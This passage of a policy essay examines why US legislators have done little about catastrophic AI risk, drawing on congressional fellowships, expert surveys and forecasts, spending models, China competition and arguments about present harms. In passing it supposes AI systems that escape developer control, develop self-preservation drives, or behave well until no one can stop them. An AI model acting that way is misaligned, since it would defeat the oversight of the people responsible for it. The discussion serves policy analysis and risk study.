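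In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Joseph Carlsmith worked, was funding Horizon's fellows, some of whom were in offices working on AI rules. The foundation's main donor was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Critics said the foundation was steering Congress towards speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also said it had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which might benefit from strict licensing if smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Two months later *Politico* reported that companies including Google and Microsoft had helped pay for a group of AI fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

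The programmes replied that their funders did not choose the fellows or decide where they worked. Congressional offices also interview the fellows and can ignore their advice. These are reasonable answers to the charge that funders give fellows orders, but a funder can also influence Congress by choosing which specialists to pay for. If a foundation pays for 20 specialists in catastrophic risk and nobody pays for specialists in discrimination, legislators will hear more about catastrophe. If the fellows were meant to spread alarm, they had little visible success, because few members of Congress had publicly expressed concern by January 2026. They may have had more influence on the drafting of bills, which is harder to observe.

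Similar criticism applies to groups that legislators set up themselves. MeriTalk reported that in December 2025 House Democrats launched a commission to develop expertise on AI during 2026, in partnership with what they called the "innovation community". According to Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025), its leaders were among the House Democrats with the closest ties to the technology industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) argues that Congress should not have to rely solely on a salesman to explain the risks of a product. Publicly funded staff would reduce this dependence on industry, but a new office that borrowed its engineers from AI companies would bring some of it back.

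### The proposed select committee

In September 2026 Gallego and another Democratic senator, Ben Ray Luján, called for a select committee on AI, a special panel that would work alongside the Senate's permanent committees. Luján said Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep pace with the technology, according to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Gallego wanted a panel with members and leaders from both parties that would recommend legislation and could subpoena documents and witnesses. With subpoena power, senators could demand internal test results that a company had not volunteered to the government's testers. The committee could also hire specialists and keep them longer than the one year that a fellow serves.

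John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea after the Democrats won the midterm elections. In a letter of 19 November, he asked the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to consider a select committee that would "complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers, stronger oversight by existing committees and a revived OTA (Giella, 2026). A spokesperson for Schumer said the senator had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January.

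Select committees usually can't send bills to the floor, so the permanent committees would still decide what happened to most recommendations. Democrats would also probably need Republican votes to create a select committee, because opponents can block a Senate resolution unless 60 senators agree to end debate, and Hickenlooper expected his party to hold at most 56 seats. His argument that the committee could help position Democrats as the party Americans trust is unlikely to attract those votes.

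The Senate has already tried giving its members a lot of expert advice about AI. In the autumn of 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine private "AI Insight Forums" with executives, researchers and campaigners, including one session on doomsday scenarios. The senators' May 2024 roadmap left most of the legislation to the permanent committees, and no federal law on catastrophic risk followed.

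## Disagreement among experts about the size of the risk

Legislators who ask AI experts how likely the technology is to cause an existential catastrophe can get very different answers. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has put the probability below 1%, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, has put it at 99%. Much of that gap reflects real disagreement, and months of structured argument between experts have done little to close it. But survey results also differ because researchers have asked about very different events, from an expensive cyberattack to the death of everyone on Earth, and officials who see only the headline percentages can easily mistake one event for another.

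### What researchers asked and what experts answered

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, run by the research group AI Impacts. Half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 answered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates how worried AI researchers are.

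A team at University College London instead asked AI researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, and 10.6% mentioned malicious use. It concludes that researchers are not concerned about the existential threat, which goes too far, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The two surveys are compatible, but an official who saw only one would get a badly distorted picture of the field.

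The highest recent estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each kind, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

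The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

These numbers are alarming partly because the threshold is low. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, or did comparable damage to society, such as a global collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so an AI accident that caused similar financial losses would qualify. Human extinction would kill more than 8,000 times as many people as the million-death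 threshold requires. Readers also can't add the 18 probabilities together to get the overall chance of a catastrophe, because the risks overlap, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one would occur.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks a regular panel about both small and enormous harms from AI. The panel includes several hundred experts in AI, economics and policy, as well as superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the institute's latest risk questions, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters have a reputation for scepticism, but their median on this question was slightly higher, at 70%.

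The institute also asked experts how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Their answers depended on how fast AI improves. The median estimate was 2% if AI remains a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

The institute had put the question of extinction to 169 people in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The table compares the main results.

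| Source | Event | By | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable social damage, for each risk separately | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity killed | 2030 | Experts 0.08% with slow progress, 1% with rapid progress |
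| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity killed | 2100 | Experts 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| 2022 tournament | Human extinction | 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |

Different thresholds do not explain all of the disagreement. The median expert in the 2026 panel gave the smaller event a one in four chance of happening by 2031, if it happened at all. Multiplying that by 62% gives an overall chance of roughly 15%. The Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophe from a single kind of risk by about the same date at 21.5%, even though their definition required far more deaths unless the catastrophe met the financial or social condition. They seem to be more worried than the institute's panel. Some of the difference may come from their wider definition of harm, and some from the Delphi study's use of averages, which a few very high answers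 can raise, whereas the institute reports medians. The Delphi researchers also recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom nominated themselves, and specialists may be especially worried about the subject they chose to study.

The gap between the slow and rapid scenarios matters because the speed of progress is in dispute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who warn that superintelligence is imminent. The panel's figures for rapid progress are therefore more relevant to an official who believes the company heads, and by 2100 they are five times as high as the figures for slow progress.

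### Why experts disagree

Discussion does not seem to narrow the disagreement much. In a follow-up to the 2022 tournament, the institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI discuss their differences. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Experts are also unsure of their own answers. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation across all the questions on the institute's regular panel to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

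One possible explanation for the disagreement is that many AI researchers don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people, two-thirds of them academics. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. Respondents rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and said how well they knew certain terms.

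The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that an off switch would work. Those in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Only 21% of all respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, although Bostrom's version of it is central to the argument about losing control. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% thought we could always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

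Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The cause could also run the other way, since people who fear AI have a reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention extinction, but none clearly changed people's minds. A five-minute reading is a weak test, but one would expect at least a small effect if ignorance were the main problem.

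The survey also shows that experts' positions are less opposed than they sound. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but a legislator who hears only from the most confident people on each side will probably never hear them combined.

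In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down long interviews with experts on the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them, with two people checking the results for 30 speakers. They found 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, 106 pessimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones to find where the two arguments in each pair diverged.

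Optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, more than about current facts or values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly powerful systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop defences along the way, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages much as a spam filter does. Yampolskiy thinks that permanently controlling a superintelligence would be like writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of errors for a century or more, with no second chance after a mistake.

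The guests of one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, and most of the arguments relied on at least one unstated premise that the language models had to infer. But the result fits the institute's long discussions, which also traced much of the disagreement to different expectations about how the world works. Evidence can in principle settle such questions, unlike conflicts of values, but the most decisive evidence would come from systems that nobody has built yet.

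### Whether officials can use the numbers

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on forecasts of this risk at all. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident by counting past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. There is no reference class for human extinction caused by AI. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, which people sometimes use instead, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

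Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of asteroids. Astronomers can work out how often large impacts should occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. No tested theory links progress in AI to a loss of control in this way.

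That leaves personal judgement, but a forecaster's good record on ordinary events gives officials very little reason to trust their forecasts of rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster could exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, yet under a common scoring method it would take around 100 million forecasts to be confident which of the two was better. The available records also don't show whether experts or superforecasters are better judges of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had known answers by mid-2025, although their median forecasts for extinction had differed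 by a factor of eight.

Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper concern is legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that a guess is not a good enough reason, even when it is expressed as a percentage. They also doubt that officials understand the percentages. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

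The criticism is convincing about precision, since nobody should treat 3% as meaningfully different from 5%. But officials still have to make some estimate, because leaving AI unregulated is sensible only if the danger is small or if rules would do little to reduce it, and both are judgements about probability. As a reader of the essay pointed out, uncertainty can support regulation as well as inaction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event.

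Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit people's freedom. That is reasonable for a policy like a ban on publishing powerful models, which would seriously harm many companies and researchers. It is a much weaker argument against a requirement to report accidents. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. An official can follow that advice without deciding whose estimate is right, though a worried official would also want to check that the policies were adequate if the risk turned out to be high.

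### Waiting for more evidence

A related dispute is about how much evidence a government should have before it regulates. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. One of his objections was that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their abilities were heading.

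Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell responded to arguments of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is essential but argue that too high a standard of evidence makes governments systematically neglect certain risks. Evidence is easiest to gather about harms that have happened before and are simple to measure. Companies also control much of the information about their own systems. In the 1960s, tobacco companies used calls for more research to delay regulation, and fossil fuel companies later did the same.

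The tobacco comparison is only partly fair. By the mid-1960s, researchers had studied large numbers of smokers and knew how much more often they died of lung cancer than nonsmokers, and nobody can do a similar study of an AI takeover. But the paper's proposal does not depend on the comparison. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for them, including incident reporting, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection. California did some of this a year after the veto, when Newsom signed the 2025 law on safety protocols and incident reports.

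Whether it is safe to wait for stronger evidence depends on whether smaller disasters will come first. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose useless rules, while those that wait may be unprepared. Some of the forecasters on the institute's 2026 panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity. This seems likely with cyberattacks, because attackers would probably do serious local damage before they could do it everywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares most fear a system that behaves well until no one can stop it, which would give far less warning.

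### How much spending an uncertain risk would justify

Economists have tried to work out what a government should do if it takes one of these probabilities seriously. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per head.

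In the model, people spend a share of GDP, *s*, on reducing the risk each year for a decade. At the end of the decade AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. The best share satisfies this formula:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *δ* (delta) is the probability of extinction, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their annual consumption. The effectiveness of spending, *η* (eta), is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. For a rough lower bound, Jones takes *η* as 0.01, *δ* as 1% and *v* as 180 (about $10 million divided by $56,000). The right-hand side is then 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP a year.

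This shortcut treats effectiveness and risk as fixed, although both change as a country spends more. In the full model, Jones assumes that half of the risk would remain however much a country spent. Effectiveness depends on how much of the other half a country could remove by spending a year's GDP. The table gives the best level of annual spending for two probabilities and two levels of effectiveness.

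| Probability of extinction | A year's GDP removes 50% of the avoidable risk | A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 7.2% of GDP |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | Nothing |

Jones reports three of these results, and the zero comes from changing both values at once in the same equations. Halving the probability roughly halves the spending if policy works fairly well, but eliminates the case for spending anything if it works badly. On these assumptions, the risk has to exceed about 0.24% to justify any spending in the first column and about 0.73% in the second. People who disagree about the probability can agree to fund a policy that is effective enough, but still disagree about whether to fund a weak one.

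The baseline of 1% is lower than the medians in the AI Impacts survey, which were 5% or 10% depending on the wording, although respondents were not estimating the risk for a single decade. Jones also ran the model with 10 million combinations of assumptions, with the probability of extinction ranging from 0 to 2%. The best choice was to spend nothing to reduce the risk in about a third of them, and at least 1% of GDP a year in 65%. One percent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion, about 30,000 times the maximum Congress provided to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for fiscal 2026. These calculations do not count the lives of future generations.

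The calculation is weakest on the effectiveness of spending, because nobody knows what $300 billion a year of AI safety work would achieve, or whether there are enough researchers to spend it on. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that even with probabilities of catastrophe around 1%, at the bottom of the range of expert opinion, a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger. But it compares a risky future with one in which the spending removes the risk completely, so the result is better read as the value of a perfect solution than as a budget. Both models support spending far more than governments do now, though neither estimates how much of the money would be wasted.

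### Cause or excuse?

Governments regularly act while their experts disagree. In 2011, Barack Obama ordered a raid on a compound in Pakistan although his advisers' estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living there ranged from about 40% to 95%. In 1976, the Ford administration began vaccinating Americans against a new swine flu without knowing how likely a pandemic was. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. Researchers linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness, so the case is also a warning about acting on a weak forecast. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, according to Jones, who doesn't claim that this was the right amount to give up.

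In all these cases, officials knew that such threats were real, because terrorists and influenza had already killed many people. Experts disagreed only about the particular threat at hand. With AI, some experts doubt that the worst kind of event can happen at all. Officials therefore understandably hesitate over very costly measures, such as a ban on superintelligence, and disagreement among experts is probably a real cause of inaction on those measures.

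Expert disagreement is a much poorer explanation for the failure to pass modest measures. Only 17% of Field's respondents thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. The Delphi experts disagreed most about how likely the very worst outcomes were, but for most risks they assigned a high level of responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. Incident reporting would be useful on almost any view of the danger. If disagreement about probabilities were the main obstacle, we would expect Congress to have passed such measures first, but by August 2026 the federal bills on incident reporting and whistleblowers had stalled along with the more demanding ones. This is at best suggestive, since most bills fail for reasons unrelated to experts.

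Many members of Congress became alarmed in September 2026, although experts had not come any closer to agreement. Politicians can nearly always find a credentialed expert who supports what they already want to do, and opinions on AI vary enough for both sides to find one. Forecasters don't seem to expect governments to wait for a consensus either. In the 2026 panel, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

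## Competing priorities: time, the economy, China and present harms

Even a legislator who believes the most worried experts has to take time away from wars, prices, elections and constituents' problems to work on AI. Some priorities also give officials a reason to oppose AI safety rules. For example, a legislator who thinks a bill would help China will vote against it whenever it comes up. This is a more serious obstacle than a lack of time, which may only delay work on the bill.

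### Time and attention

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who work on policy about what stops governments from dealing with catastrophic risks from new technology. The interviews took place in late 2019 and 2020. Some of the interviewees were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and the rest worked for civil society groups or companies. All of them dealt with AI or biotechnology, though not all worked directly on catastrophic risk. Nathan and Hyams started with contacts they trusted and recruited others through them, which gave them access to some very senior people. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and also covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years and how well governments were handling them. Nathan and Hyams labelled the ideas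 in the transcripts and grouped the labels into four themes.

One theme in the interviews was scepticism about governments' preparations, not about the risks. Several interviewees expected governments to act only after a disaster. One adviser predicted in late 2019 that the world would take pandemics seriously only once something had happened, and Covid-19 arrived within months. One person who writes AI policy was not sure what the response to a big international crisis involving AI would be.

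Nathan and Hyams group interviewees' comments about power and incentives under "realism". A senior epidemiologist said public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat each emergency as an unpredictable event. An international civil servant described colleagues who respond to member states' mandates, the 24-hour news cycle and rival agencies, and have no incentive to look at risk.

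The other two themes were more hopeful. Under "influence", interviewees said individuals could still change policy, often through small changes of wording. One described persuading a senior aide to a member of Congress to alter a few words in a directive, which led to significant funding for research on the ethics of one such risk. The interviewee said the member neither cared about the issue nor understood it. Under "governance outside of government", several interviewees found codes of conduct, research funders and investors more promising than governments.

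Nathan and Hyams then sorted the obstacles into individual, institutional and societal ones. They found no new individual obstacles. The institutional ones were incentives to think short term, a tendency for the subject to drop off the agenda, and the lack of a vocabulary that officials recognise. One interviewee thought the phrase "global catastrophic risk" scared senior leaders and that "tail end risk mitigation" might work better. The societal obstacles were economic and strategic competition.

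These obstacles require different remedies. One interviewee compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", and Nathan and Hyams concluded that governments neglect catastrophic risk partly by accident, because their attention is overstretched. A permanent office that keeps the subject in front of officials could help. It would do much less about competition between states, which gives governments strategic reasons to resist restraint.

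The study is more useful for identifying obstacles than for ranking them. Sixteen interviewees are too few to show how common a view is, and Nathan and Hyams don't claim otherwise. None of the interviewees was an elected politician, some had already taken an interest in catastrophic risk, and all the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released.

Clark (2025), Anthropic's head of policy, imagined how little attention a senior official has to spare in "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult", an essay in his newsletter, *Import AI 410*. (Eschatology concerns beliefs about the end of the world.) The official thinks about a land war in Europe while making coffee, worries about inflation over breakfast, and notes on the way to work that the United States and China seem bound to collide. A classified briefing describes seventeen groups planning attacks. Then a young person with a PhD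 says that "something akin to god is coming in two years" and that everyone will die unless the official makes it a priority now. Clark thinks people with this message often don't realise how crazy they sound.

An official who takes the message seriously has to find time to learn about AI, or add it to the work of staff who already have too much. The experts then contradict one another. Every available policy also has a cost:

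- Export controls take revenue from a very large industry and increase tension with other countries.
- A new government institute needs people or money that other deserving groups also want.
- To get voluntary commitments, a small team has to negotiate with companies that have more staff and far better information.
- A law uses up political favours, and opponents can attack its consequences for years.

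If all this succeeds, the official has averted or delayed a catastrophe that most people never knew about, and it is very hard to tell whether the policy did any good. The worried expert then comes back and says these steps were the minimum needed to buy time.

Clark made this day up, and he works for a company that such an official might regulate, so the essay is not evidence of what officials think. Its description of the official's incentives is convincing, though, because people can see the drawbacks of a precaution but not the disaster it prevented.

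### Elections

Voters add to this problem. In a 2009 study of US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Voters have some chance to learn which governments prepared for floods and storms, because these happen every year, but they have had no chance to learn which governments prepared for an AI catastrophe.

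If short terms discourage legislators from working on distant risks, senators, who serve six-year terms, should engage more than House members, who serve two-year terms. Amram's grades for the incoming Congress fit this, with about 42% of senators and about 28% of House members rated as having taken catastrophic risk seriously. But senators also have more staff to help them learn about AI, and they get more press coverage, which leaves more statements for a researcher to find.

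The events of September 2026 fit this explanation less well. Many members of Congress became alarmed about AI less than two months before the midterm elections, when they would be expected to focus most on what would win votes that year. Perhaps they thought AI had become a vote-winning issue, in which case elections can also push legislators towards the subject.

Members had no more free time that September than before. A shortage of time explains why legislators neglect low priorities, but not why AI had been such a low priority. According to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, anyone who judged AI in earlier years only by what it could already do saw something mundane, like a new consumer app or a cryptocurrency. That made it hard to persuade most policymakers to intervene. He acknowledges that even willing officials would have struggled to design good rules for effects that had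 not yet appeared.

### The economy

Officials who want economic growth often see AI as a source of it and safety rules as a cost. Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025). Those costs would fall on American companies within a few years, while the benefits of preventing a catastrophe would go to the whole world at an unknown date. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees described a related fear, that a country that regulates alone may drive businesses to places that don't.

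Legislators also seem to avoid AI legislation when the economy is weak. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, examined 181 AI bills that American states considered between 2018 and 2022, of which 27 became law. They estimated how a state's chance of adopting an AI law in a given year varied with unemployment, inflation, income, education, party control and other factors. States were less likely to propose or adopt such laws when unemployment or inflation was higher, so the pattern does not come only from bills failing late in the process.

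Parinandi and colleagues suggest that lawmakers worried that promoting an AI bill could make them seem indifferent to voters who fear for their jobs and may see AI as a threat. This is a guess, since nobody asked the legislators. The inflation figure is also national, with one value per year, so the result depends on comparing about half a dozen years. Unemployment was highest in 2020, when the pandemic interrupted many legislative sessions and took up much of the rest. The analysis allowed for a steady trend over time but did not separately measure the pandemic. States might therefore have passed fewer AI laws that year because they were busy, whatever legislators thought about voters.

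The bills were about consumer protection and economic development, such as limits on facial recognition or partnerships between universities and business, so they are weak evidence of how a recession would affect a bill on catastrophic risk. The relationship between the economy and AI bills may also have changed since 2022. If voters blame AI for unemployment, legislators have more reason to introduce AI bills when the economy is weak.

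### China

The argument about China is unusual because people who make it can accept the most dramatic forecasts about AI. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military and economic power, then a hostile state getting it first would be terrible, and any rule that slows American companies makes that more likely. Someone who expects AI to be only moderately useful has little reason to fear coming second. Warnings about how powerful AI will become can therefore persuade officials to speed up its development.

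At the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's June 2025 hearing, Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably scared many of his colleagues (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). He recalled a witness's warning that losing the AI race could trigger a global crisis and concluded, "Okay. I get it. We have got to win." He then asked about the location of data centres. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, because he thought the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century.

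Johnson also said that safety and speed were "conflicting values" and asked how much safety work might hurt America's chances. Clark replied that car makers had sold more cars by adding airbags and seat belts, and that safer AI would sell better too. Johnson said that he wanted to believe this, but that resources were scarce. He put the question to the defence scholar Thomas Mahnken, who answered "Absolutely" and said he worried more that Americans would agonise over everything that could go wrong.

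Clark's comparison works for dangers that customers notice. Drivers want airbags because they are the ones who would be hurt in a crash. A business that buys an AI system would bear almost none of the harm if the developer lost control of a later model, so it has little reason to pay extra to prevent that. Johnson was right that safety can mean going slower, at least for the risks that matter most here.

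A better reply is that a country gains nothing by winning if it can't control what it has built. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official, told the committee that the United States was in two races, an ordinary contest with China for commercial and military advantage and a race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". A system that escaped from an American company would be as dangerous to Americans as one that escaped from a Chinese company. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark likewise called winning "a necessary but not sufficient achievement".

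Whether this reply should change an official's mind depends on the size of the risk, which experts dispute. Suppose an official thinks that losing control of AI would be ten times as bad as losing the race to China. A shortcut that raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points is worth taking only if it adds less than about one percentage point to the risk of losing control. An official who thinks AI systems can't escape control will take every such shortcut.

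The reply also doesn't show that the United States should slow down alone. If China built an uncontrollable system while American companies waited, Americans would suffer anyway. Mahnken suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risks. That was too pessimistic, since China had signed the declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced models. But signing it doesn't prove restraint. Beall proposed a narrow dialogue with China about superintelligence, in case uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, while competing with it on everything else. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1963 while continuing to build weapons against each other. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in 2026.

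Beall made another point that could reassure someone like Johnson. The United States could keep its lead by slowing China down, for example by stopping the smuggling of advanced chips, and use some of the time gained to be careful. This depends on how well controls on chips work. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips to China in one year.

Officials may also have misunderstood the race with China. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. Ten months later, Kyle Chan, who studies China at Brookings, told the same committee that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). Chinese companies may have other ambitions, and governments can change their aims quickly, but if Chan is right, the United States has more time to be careful than advocates of racing assume.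 Mahnken described China as a "fast follower" that improves on other countries' inventions. If so, American companies that hurry also help China move faster.

Describing AI as a race with China can make it politically risky to suggest caution. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, an opinion piece about the 2026 Beijing summit, suggested that China was working through Bernie Sanders to prevent new American data centres. Legislators who expect such accusations, founded or not, will be more reluctant to propose limits on AI. The piece also complained that Trump and Xi gave AI little attention compared with trade, Taiwan and Iran, so leaders' time is limited even for the race with China.

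### Present harms

Some critics say that talk of catastrophe takes attention from the harm AI is already doing. In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The critics' concerns include biased decisions about jobs or loans, false information, surveillance and lost work. Richards and colleagues argued in their *Noema* essay that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a frightening story can draw everyone's attention to the same place.

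*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to pay some attention to existential risk, but it doesn't show whether that attention comes at the expense of other issues.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about AI catastrophe distract the public from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI might do. If catastrophic stories are a distraction,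 the people who read them should have cared less about immediate harms than the control group.

The table shows the average change in ratings among people who read about existential risk, compared with the control group. The first two rows use a 1–5 scale and the others use a 1–10 scale.

| What people rated | First experiment to measure it | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | +0.28 | +0.25 |
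| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it occurred | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so some differences were bound to appear by chance. After they adjusted for this, only the two effects on existential harm and the increase of 0.18 were clearly significant. The drop of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed the usual standard for significance and did not appear again in the larger experiment three weeks later. In that experiment, people in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

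The increase of 0.18 suggests that one worry about AI can even strengthen another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, argues this more generally and cites the experiments in support. The evidence is weak, since the effect was smaller and no longer significant in the last experiment, but there is even less evidence that one worry distracts from another.

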